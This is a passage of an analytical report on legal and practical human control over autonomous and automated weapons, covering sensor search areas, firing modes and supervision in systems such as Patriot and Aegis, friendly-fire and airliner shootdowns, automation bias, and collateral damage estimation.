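The invented area from the previous section held 10 armoured vehicles and 40 civilian ones. The sensor matched 90% of the armoured vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones, for an average of 9 correct matches and 2 false ones. The table shows how these results change if the sensor stays the same but the area or the traffic changes.

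| Change after the commander's assessment | Armoured vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 60 more civilian vehicles arrive and stay | 10 | 100 | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| The area doubles and adds 40 civilian vehicles | 10 | 80 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Both of these happen | 10 | 140 | 9 | 7 | 44% |
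| The area doubles and adds 10 armoured and 40 civilian vehicles | 20 | 80 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| All the armoured vehicles leave | 0 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

These figures assume that the match rates do not change, that the new civilian vehicles resemble tanks as much as the old ones do, and that the weapon is equally likely to come across any of the matches first. In practice, a convoy of heavy lorries would probably match more often than the same number of small cars, and a weapon that starts at one edge of the area is more likely to strike whatever is near that edge.

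Enlarging the search area makes each strike riskier when it adds ground that has fewer targets or that the commander knows less about. An army that enlarges a search box to avoid missing a few tanks is likely to add both kinds of ground. If the area doubles but the mix of vehicles stays the same, each strike is no riskier, because the share of wrong matches stays at 18%. However, a weapon or salvo that can strike many times then has twice as many civilian vehicles to hit.

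The worst case is that the tanks leave, because the weapon keeps searching and only civilian vehicles remain for it to match. If the sensor's errors on the 40 civilian vehicles are independent, there is an 87% chance that it accepts at least one as a target. A time limit on the search reduces this risk by giving targets that were present at launch less time to leave.

In the example, 60 vehicles arrive and stay. If they instead drove through one at a time, the area would never hold many more than 40 at once. But a weapon that searched all day would still examine all 100, and each vehicle it examined would add to the chance of a wrong match.

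### Why a large area at sea can be easier to assess

The size of an area is a poor guide to how well a commander can know it. Article 36 accepted in its 2016 paper that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land. Ships are usually few, large and slow, and little hides them from patrol aircraft. Warships are also harder to mistake for civilian vessels.

A survey showing that an area is clear of civilians can stay valid for more than an hour at sea, but in a town it may be out of date before the weapon arrives. Suppose an aircraft surveys 400 square kilometres of open sea and finds that the nearest civilian ship is 50 km outside the edge, moving at 15 knots. That ship cannot enter the area for almost two hours. In a town, a van at 30 km/h can cross a block 200 metres wide in 24 seconds, and a person can step out of a doorway at any moment.

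Warning people away is also easier at sea than in a town, where residents may have nowhere else to go. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) cites notices to mariners as an example of a precaution, along with torpedoes that sink to the bottom if they miss.

The advantage depends on what kinds of target the weapon accepts. In 2006 the RAF was also testing Brimstone's seeker at sea, and Mulholland lists among the targets Boston Whalers and Zodiacs, two makes of small boat that civilians also use. In a busy fishing ground, a weapon that accepts small boats could hit civilian ones, much as a weapon that accepts pickups could hit civilian ones on a road.

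Most governments have not said in detail how long before an attack a commander may make her legal assessment. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that the dominant view is that the assessment must be closer in time to the use of force the more changeable the surroundings are and the more likely civilians are to be there. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019), the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons, recorded a similar view, that human judgement needs to be close in time to an attack to be meaningful.

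### Assessing every possible strike

The ICRC's test is the most demanding. Before activating the weapon, the user must make sure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful across the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

Before launch, a commander would have to determine what in the area could set the weapon off and what else might enter. She would also have to judge whether each of those things would be a military objective at the moment of the strike, which requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage at that time. Finally, she would have to consider which civilians could be close to it, wherever in the area it was. If any foreseeable answer makes a strike unlawful, she has to change the plan, for instance by moving the edge of the area, shortening the search or using a different weapon. The ICRC also considers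 an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon without knowing what kinds of object, apart from the intended ones, could trigger it.

The United States' commentaries instead require that the civilian harm expected from using the weapon not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The estimate of harm must account for the civilians in the area while the weapon operates, how well the weapon selects targets, how many military objectives there are to find, the danger to civilians when the weapon strikes an objective, and how well any precautions work. These are close to the quantities in the table above. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as monitoring the weapon, to reduce the expected harm.

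The two tests can lead to different conclusions about the same area. Suppose a weapon will strike one of ten tanks, each equally likely to be hit. One is parked beside a clinic, where a strike would kill 20 civilians. The expected harm is two deaths, which a commander might judge acceptable for a tank if there were no feasible way to reduce it. Under the ICRC's test, she must consider the strike beside the clinic by itself. If 20 deaths would be excessive for one tank, she may not activate the weapon while that strike is possible.

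She could draw the box so that it leaves out the clinic. Both tests would probably require this if it were feasible, since it removes nearly all the expected harm while giving up one target. The tests differ when she cannot, perhaps because she does not know which tank is near civilians. The ICRC's test then forbids the launch, while the American one allows it if the average looks good enough.

A good reason to prefer the ICRC's test is that an acceptable average can include a strike that nobody would order if they foresaw it. But the test's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is a weak point. Almost any strike is possible in theory, since a civilian car might turn up even in empty desert, so the test is workable only if commanders may ignore remote possibilities. The ICRC gives no figure for how remote they must be. Instead, it proposes that a treaty limit the area, the duration and the number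 of strikes, and allow these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, so that a commander has fewer possibilities to consider.

### How much can one attack cover?

Both tests assume it is clear which strikes a commander is judging together. Article 36 feared that autonomy would lead commanders to group strikes too broadly. In its 2015 remarks, it said that an attack "must be bounded in time and space", tightly enough for a commander to gather and assess what she needs to know about the place. If a weapon can search a whole district for a day, a commander may be tempted to call the entire search one attack and approve it with one judgement.

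This would change the legal rules in practice without anyone amending them, because commanders would apply them to much bigger attacks. Article 36 argued in 2016 that national weapon reviews could not reliably prevent this, because the reviewers would be applying legal tests that the weapon had helped to loosen.

In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the United States points out that the legal rules concern attacks, not the firing or activation of weapons. One firing may be only part of an attack, and activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. In its example, a commander lays anti-tank mines in a mountain pass because enemy tanks might come through, though she has no particular tank in mind. The United States considers that this can be lawful, and that the same reasoning can apply to an autonomous weapon that is reliable enough.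 It adds that such a weapon might be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage.

The ICRC lists ten governments that also want to judge military advantage over an attack as a whole, including Britain, France and Germany, as well as the United States. This is sensible because the value of one strike can depend on the others. Destroying one air-defence radar, for example, may achieve little if nine others keep working. The ICRC accepts this approach for strikes that serve a common purpose, such as disabling an air-defence system, but insists that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. If the strikes are unrelated, the commander has to weigh each one separately.

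Additional Protocol I prohibits attackers from treating several clearly separate military objectives in a town or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective and bombarding the whole area. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found that states had not settled how this rule applies to a weapon that can strike several targets in one mission. Some states regard an area of heavy fighting as a military objective in itself and presume that anyone or anything inside it is a lawful target. A Brimstone search box does not depend on this presumption, because the missile still has to match a vehicle inside the box to a stored signature.

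It is also unclear when an attack starts. The SIPRI report compares two approaches. Under the first, an attack starts when a person or object comes into direct danger, which could be when the weapon is activated, identifies a possible target or selects one. Under the second, it starts with the human act that sets it in motion, much as the law on mines regulates their placement. For most autonomous weapons, the equivalent act is activation. The report allows for a possible exception if a weapon is activated elsewhere and starts searching only when it reaches its search area, as Brimstone does. On that view, Brimstone's attack might begin at the start-search point, when the crew's information is older than it was at launch.

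When an attack ends also matters, because a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, while resuming a suspended one may not. An attack could end when the weapon runs out of munitions, stops searching or destroys itself. If an operator changes the target profile halfway through, it is hard to say whether the same attack continues.

The United States is right that an attack can legally consist of more than one shot, and Article 36 does not dispute this. But the American papers set no maximum size for an attack, and the protocol's rule against treating separate objectives as one applies only where civilians are concentrated. Article 36 would limit an attack to what a commander can find out and assess, which has no fixed size either. This limit could allow an attack to cover hundreds of square kilometres of empty sea for an hour, but might allow only a few seconds in a busy street.

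## Control over how a weapon operates: firing modes and human supervision

Limits on area and time determine where a weapon can strike and for how long, but not what people do while it is operating. A captain who restricts a ship's gun to one sector of the sky for ten minutes must still choose a firing mode, which determines whether a sailor has to approve each burst. Armed forces have the longest experience with this choice in air defence, where an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond.

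*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes limits on the weapon and its surroundings from control through "human–machine interaction", which includes supervising the weapon and intervening where necessary. Supervision has to deal with whatever those limits leave uncertain. If an airliner could cross the defended sector, for example, someone or something has to recognise it before the weapon fires.

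### What changes between firing modes

An air-defence system consists of radars, a command module, launchers and interceptors, which can be missiles or shells. The radars find an object and follow it. The command module classifies the object from features such as its speed and path, and ranks the threats if there are several. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite a count of at least 89 armed forces that use such systems. The main modes differ in what makes the system fire:

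| Mode | What the machine does | What makes it fire | How a person prevents a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows what the radar has found | A person chooses a target and launches | By not launching |
| Semi-automatic | Also classifies objects and prepares the engagement | A person approves the engagement | By withholding approval |
| Automatic | Does all of this and then fires | An object meets the preset conditions | By stepping in before it fires |

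If the operator is distracted or undecided, the weapon does not fire in semi-automatic mode but can fire in automatic mode. Automatic mode with a person watching is a form of supervised operation, which specialists also call having a human "on the loop".

Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that gives warships a last defence against missiles. Watts told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that it can reportedly track six targets at once and, in automatic mode, engages missiles without immediate human supervision. In 2014 Lord Astor, the minister who had made the British pledge on human control, said that with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Both statements can be true if switching on automatic mode counts as the authorisation, but then one decision authorises every later shot, including shots at objects nobody had seen when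 it was made.

Armies use a land version of Phalanx to protect bases from rockets and mortar rounds, a kind of defence known as C-RAM. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an expert meeting, describes how it works. The computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which the system may fire. A commander decides when to activate the system, watches it and can switch it off at any time. Rounds that miss their target destroy themselves in the air.

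Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, connects a warship's radars, computers and weapons. Its current radar can reportedly track more than a hundred objects. According to Bode and Watts, Aegis can fire automatically in some circumstances, but in its best-known accident a captain gave the order to fire.

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its firing modes, drawing on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on air defence, much of it as a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

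Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly, so it can mistake far more objects for missiles. Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

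That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for people to control each step. Officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A report for a congressional committee put the share at under 9%, as Bode and Watts note. The Army still trusted automatic mode after the war, and over the next decade it gave operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced soldiers.

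### Active protection: no time to approve a shot

Active protection systems shield armoured vehicles from rockets and missiles. One of them, Trophy, had been in operational use for five years when experts discussed it at the ICRC's 2016 meeting. Once the crew switches it on, its radar searches for incoming objects. If the computer calculates that an object will hit the vehicle, the system fires small metal balls at that object.

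A grenade flying at 200 metres per second covers 100 metres in half a second. Nobody can look at a screen, recognise the grenade and press a button in that time, so the crew cannot approve or veto the shot. They can only decide when to have the system on, considering who is close enough for the metal balls to hit.

The lack of human approval is easier to accept in tank protection systems than in air defence because the target profile excludes almost everything. Few civilian objects fly straight at a tank at the speed of a rocket. A Patriot radar may be tracking hundreds of aircraft, and its software can misclassify some of them as missiles.

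### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the airport there, and Iran had moved three F-14 fighters to it, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

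The crew of the Vincennes had reason to fear an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had watched the jet approach and decided not to fire. The US then gave its commanders in the region much more freedom to shoot. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off.

According to Bode and Watts, the airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and the crew took it for an F-14 coming towards them. They radioed warnings, but the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to those channels. Aegis first labelled the aircraft as track 4474, then automatically relabelled it 4131, and 4474 went to an American plane landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. His crew told him that the approaching aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when the system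 showed it climbing. The reused number may explain the mistake, since anyone who looked up 4474 would have found a descending plane. The officer responsible for air defence did not check, and at 10:51 the captain decided to fire.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the official inquiry found Aegis had been "working exceptionally well", though its displays could have been clearer. The inquiry considered combat stress a likely and significant factor. The memos accompanying the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) approve the findings and request the withdrawal of an administrative censure.

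Another American ship nearby, USS Sides, had the same radar data but did not have Aegis. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. A crew could therefore judge the aircraft correctly in the time available, though the Sides was probably under less pressure than the ships fighting the gunboats.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

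Patriot checks for friendly aircraft by sending a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on the aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado's equipment did not answer. FlightGlobal reported that it had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Bode and Watts quote the ministry's finding that the Army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The ministry also found the target profile too general, because its designers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on the known threat from Iraq.

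The two governments emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF and said that the battery's crew had fired in perceived self-defence under existing rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the jet and that the IFF failure was one of several contributing factors. The British inquiry also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor. The battery probably lacked its normal links to other units, since FlightGlobal connects the autonomous operation to the communications equipment.

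After the accident, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it would not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, the director only meant to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired, and Hawley believes the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found none and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 in the area. According to The Register (2004), the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

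An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated both shootings and a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It identified three shortfalls. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war that took place.

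Patriot made 11 engagements in that war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot mistakenly engaged about one in 20,000. Those two mistakes were still 18% of its engagements. As with the civilian vehicles in the earlier examples, a small error rate produced a large share of wrong matches.

### Machine error, crew error and the design of the task

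"Human error" describes these accidents poorly, because in each one the military had divided the work between crew and machine in a way that made a mistake more likely.

| Accident | Machine or equipment | Crew | Design of the shared task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No fault in Aegis, according to the official inquiry | Misread a climbing aircraft as descending and did not check | The system reused a track number, and its displays were unclear |
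| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot classified a jet as a missile, and the jet's IFF failed | Accepted the classification and fired, within its rules | Broad target profile, training to trust the system, poor links to other units |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Radar interference created a false missile | Ordered launchers to "ready" without intending to fire | In automatic mode, the order to prepare was also the order to fire |

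Each kind of error needs a different remedy. More training might have reminded the tactical director what "ready" would do, but a launcher that needed a separate command to fire would have protected the F/A-18 even if the director forgot. For the Tornado, a narrower profile might have prevented the false classification, and working IFF would have given the crew a reason to doubt it.

Design faults are also the easiest to miss when investigators look for a person or component that failed. Aegis changed the track number as its designers intended, so the inquiry could truthfully report finding no anomalies.

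### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bode and Watts see this bias in the Patriot shootings, and the Army had encouraged it. For twelve years Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

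Trusting the system was a reasonable habit on average. An operator who approved all 11 of Patriot's engagements in 2003 would have been right nine times, and hesitating over a real missile could have led to deaths. But a supervisor is there to catch the other two, and she gets little practice at recognising them because most of the time the machine is right or nothing is happening. An American general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

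Hawley adds that people who only monitor a system become less familiar with it. They take longer to notice a problem and to take over. More automation can therefore require more training, because the operator has to understand both the air battle and the software handling it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their trust in it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary adults who were not under attack, so the result cannot be used to predict how often military crews will make mistakes. But it gives reason to worry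 about short courses that teach soldiers what a system can do without showing them how it fails.

Teaching crews to distrust a weapon's automation does not make their supervision reliable. On the USS Vincennes, the Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending and shot it down. Some analysts therefore treat the accident as a case of too little trust in the system.

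### Has supervision become meaningless?

Bode and Watts argue that these accidents are part of a wider trend. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems, of which 11 are short-range, 11 defend larger areas and six intercept ballistic missiles. They recorded each system's automated functions and later upgrades, using manufacturers' material, government documents, think-tank reports and press coverage. Where they could, they also noted how quickly the system responds and how many targets it can handle at once.

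They then studied five shootdowns in detail: Iran Air 655, the two jets in 2003, and two more airliners. A Russian-made Buk system shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people, and an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 over Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176.

Bode and Watts conclude that upgrades over several decades have left operators with a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex". Operators mostly watch, but they must catch a rare error within seconds. Several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. Bode and Watts consider human control meaningless in some of these decisions. They also fear that governments are coming to accept this small role as normal because so many armed forces already use the systems.

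The catalogue is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how crews use them. Manufacturers supplied some of the figures, and governments keep most rules of engagement secret. Bode and Watts acknowledge these limits and call their entries indicative. They also chose accidents for close study, which helps explain how supervision fails but doesn't show how often it works.

Not all five cases point to automatic firing as the cause. A captain ordered the shot at Iran Air 655, and in the Tornado case the crew decided to launch, according to the ministry's account. Nobody has established which mode the Buk vehicle that shot down the Malaysian airliner was in, but it was probably working without its command vehicle and main radar, which would have made it hard for its crew to tell an airliner from a military transport.

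In Tehran, the operator had been warned of incoming cruise missiles and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. He tried to get permission to fire but could not reach his superiors. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. The cases support their argument about crews having too little information and time more strongly than the claim that automation itself took control away.

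### The case for automatic defence

Armed forces can cite the people these systems protect. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot successfully engaged eight of nine missiles in 2003, and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said that Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, had a success rate of almost 90% but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as possible threats.

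Many systems also work within narrow limits. Another speaker said that C-RAM operated only for limited periods and had no reported collateral damage in 11 years. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control, because they attack munitions, operate under tight restrictions and can be overridden by a person. This argument is more convincing for a gun that shoots at mortar rounds than for a long-range system in busy airspace.

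The third part of the defence is that armed forces learn from accidents. After Iran Air 655, the US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. After 2003, the Army added oversight of Patriot's engagement decisions, included similar incidents in its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications.

Hawley gives the Army credit for this, especially for accepting that Patriot can be wrong. But writing in 2017, he found that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved on before they became experts. The same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

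Extra control can also make a weapon less effective. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and made them ask for permission each time. A ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission. Hawley says that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley agrees that the Army trusted the automatic mode too much, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automatic system, regardless of training. He also accepts that automatic firing is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because an operator who checked each target would let some through.

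### What a working veto needs

In automatic mode, people control individual shots only if they can stop them. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, require informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an action is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. Bode and Watts ask that operators understand how the system selects targets, know the situation around them and be able to question the system's choices. These requirements and the accidents suggest that an operator's veto depends on having the time, information, understanding and authority to use it.

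When several targets arrive at once, the operator has to divide the available time among them. Russia's S-400 reportedly responds in nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets simultaneously. If all 36 appeared together, one operator would have less than 0.3 seconds for each. That is too little time to veto individual shots, so she could only switch off automatic mode, which would also stop the defence against real missiles. But more time is not enough by itself, since the captain of the USS Vincennes had four minutes and still shot down a civilian airliner.

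The operator also needs information that could show the classification to be wrong, such as a flight plan or data from a second radar or a camera. If her screen shows only "anti-radiation missile", she has nothing to check that label against. This information can come from machines. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and they consider the pilot to be in control.

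Operators need to understand the system's weaknesses to know when to doubt it. The Army knew before 2003 that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but it treated this as a software problem it would soon fix and did not prepare crews for it. Operators also need to understand their own commands, as the order to bring launchers to ready showed. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases, because crews who have practised only routine drills are likely to fail in the same unusual situations as the software.

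Authority means that the person who sees the mistake is allowed to act on it in time. Moving the decision to a higher headquarters can bring in better information about friendly aircraft, but it uses up seconds and depends on a working radio link. The authority must also be usable. After the attack on the Stark, commanders knew that holding fire could get their own crew killed. An operator who expects blame only for hesitating will rarely use a veto.

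Where these conditions cannot all be met, people have to exercise control earlier or choose another firing mode. In Afghanistan, the RAF had a person guide each Brimstone to its target. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If a battery does not fire into such a corridor, a jet inside it is safe even when its IFF has failed and the operator mistakes it for a missile.

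## Control over effects: warheads, blast and expected harm

A timely veto can stop a strike on the wrong target, but a strike on the right one can still kill people nearby. Whether or not the target is lawful, the number killed depends on how far the explosion reaches and who is within that distance.

In its 2016 paper, Article 36 contrasted a heavy explosive weapon, which spreads blast and fragments over a large radius, with an explosively formed projectile, which has no fragmentation effects. Sensor-fused munitions use the second kind of warhead, which fires a metal slug in one direction. Someone standing well to the side of a targeted tank is in much less danger from the slug than from a large bomb, but this does not protect the passengers of a bus that the sensor mistakes for a tank.

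### Why the radius matters so much

Suppose a warhead can harm people within 25 metres of where it explodes, in a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, spread evenly and without shelter. A circle of that radius covers about 1,960 square metres and contains about 10 people. If the radius is 100 metres instead, the circle covers about 31,400 square metres and contains about 157 people. Area grows with the square of the radius, so a radius four times as long gives 16 times the area and 16 times as many people within it.

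These figures are the number of people at risk, not the number who would die. The danger falls with distance but does not end at the edge of the circle, and walls protect some people but collapse on others. People are also concentrated in certain places. In a market with one person for every two square metres, the 25-metre circle would contain about 980 people, six times as many as the 100-metre circle in the town with an evenly spread population.

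Poor accuracy enlarges the area at risk, as a larger warhead does. If a warhead harms people within 25 metres and might land up to 25 metres from the aim point, the planner has to consider everyone within 50 metres of the aim point. That is four times the area the planner would have to consider if the warhead were certain to land where the crew aimed it.

### What a commander can choose

A commander usually has several ways to attack the same target. Most of the choices that reduce harm to civilians have a cost:

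| Choice | How it can reduce harm | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Munition | A smaller or more accurate weapon endangers a smaller area | It may not destroy the target |
| Fuze setting | Exploding inside the target or below ground contains many of the fragments | The explosion may throw out debris or do less damage to the target |
| Angle of attack | The most dangerous side of the explosion can face away from homes | The aircraft may have to fly over enemy defences |
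| Aim point | Moving it can take a neighbouring building out of range | The weapon may miss the part that matters |
| Timing | An office may be empty at night | The target may have left by then |
| Number of rounds | Fewer explosions endanger fewer people | The attack is more likely to fail |

A setting that protects one group of civilians can endanger another. Exploding a warhead in the air reduces the damage to buildings but puts people outdoors at greater risk from fragments. The commander therefore needs to know whether people are likely to be indoors or out.

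### How militaries estimate harm before an attack

Collateral damage estimation is the forecasting of harm to civilians and their property. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its method as a "decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework". Similarly, under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), other factors may outweigh the estimate, and nobody should use it as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

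American analysts first confirm that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. They then work through up to five levels:

| Level | What the analysts examine | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether anything protected is within reach of almost any conventional US weapon | An attack with no restrictions on how to carry it out |
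| 2 | The same question for precision-guided weapons as a group | An attack with a precision-guided weapon |
| 3 | The reach of the particular weapon | An attack with that weapon, used in the way they analysed |
| 4 | The effect of its blast on the types of building nearby | An attack with that weapon, usually with a fuze setting that contains the fragments |
| 5 | The expected number of civilian casualties | An attack within a set casualty limit, sometimes only by day or by night |

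They normally stop at the first level that gives a low result. Some targets, such as a building that both soldiers and civilians use, always go to level 5. Each further level tends to add restrictions, which protect civilians but can put the mission or the attacking forces at greater risk.

People can still be hurt when the result is low. At the first three levels, the circle ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, so someone just outside it could still be in considerable danger.

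At level 5, analysts estimate casualties for each building or outdoor area in the circle. They multiply the affected floor area, in thousands of square feet, by the number of people expected per thousand square feet and by a casualty factor. For a building, the factor is 1 if any part of it is in the inner half of the circle and 0.25 if it is only in the outer half. The expected number of people comes from regional tables, which give daytime and nighttime figures for homes, schools, shops and other places, or from better local intelligence.

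Suppose 6,000 square feet of a block of flats are within reach, with invented densities of one person per thousand square feet by day and four by night. If the block is partly in the inner half of the circle, the estimate is 6 casualties by day and 24 by night. If it is only in the outer half, the estimates are 1.5 and 6. The analysts round up the total for the whole target.

The rules of engagement set the limit, which the manual calls the noncombatant casualty cut-off value. With a limit of 10, the first attack could go ahead only by day. If the estimate is above the limit at every available time, the result is "high", and the Defense Secretary or the president must approve the attack unless they have delegated that power.

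The trade publication Defense Daily describes the cut-off as a way to send decisions up from the strike commander to the air operations centre and, if necessary, to the president. The cut-off is not a legal test of proportionality, which depends on the target's importance. If the cut-off is 10 deaths, two could still be excessive for a minor target, and 12 might not be excessive for a very important one.

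The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, and the current edition of the manual is classified, according to Defense Daily. The 2015 edition therefore explains how the method worked but not which limits American commanders use now. Article 36 asked governments for this kind of information in 2014.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not count secondary explosions, such as from ammunition stored in the target. It also leaves out passers-by whose presence analysts cannot predict, including pedestrians and people in passing cars. In the radius example, all 157 people were outdoors, so the estimate could miss most of them unless analysts had intelligence of a predictable crowd, such as rush-hour traffic or a football match.

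Later deaths are even harder to estimate. Analysts consider toxic clouds and floods from damaged canals and dams, and they treat major civilian power lines as protected objects. But the casualty formula includes only people in the buildings and areas that the weapon reaches. It omits patients who die when a hospital loses power and families who fall ill after a strike breaks a water main. An attack could therefore receive a low casualty estimate and still cause many deaths over the following weeks.

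The law also covers these deaths. In the ICRC's view, a commander must consider all indirect harm she can reasonably foresee, however far away or long after the attack it occurs. If she knows that a pumping station supplies a whole district, for example, she would have to consider the harm to the district from losing that supply, even if no one works at the station at night.

Even an accurate estimate is of little use if the target has been misidentified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that, according to feedback from operations, misidentification caused most collateral damage incidents. Estimates can also be rushed. When a target may soon disappear, a pilot or forward observer can make a spoken estimate, which the manual calls a "degraded mode" that can increase risk.

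Armed forces have to check their casualty estimates against what happened after the strikes. According to one argument reported by Defense Daily, if the model overestimates casualties, correcting it could let commanders carry out attacks they now avoid, and if it underestimates them, correcting it could protect civilians. Either correction requires reliable records of civilian harm.

### The American programme in 2025 and 2026

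In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The plan included a common database of civilian harm and training for "red teams", which challenge a plan's assumptions and help prevent mistaken identification. Congress required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which gave commands expert help.

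The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month the acting head of policy and the Army secretary proposed closing the centre or cutting it sharply. The Army also proposed scrapping the plan and the department's main instruction on civilian harm. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre.

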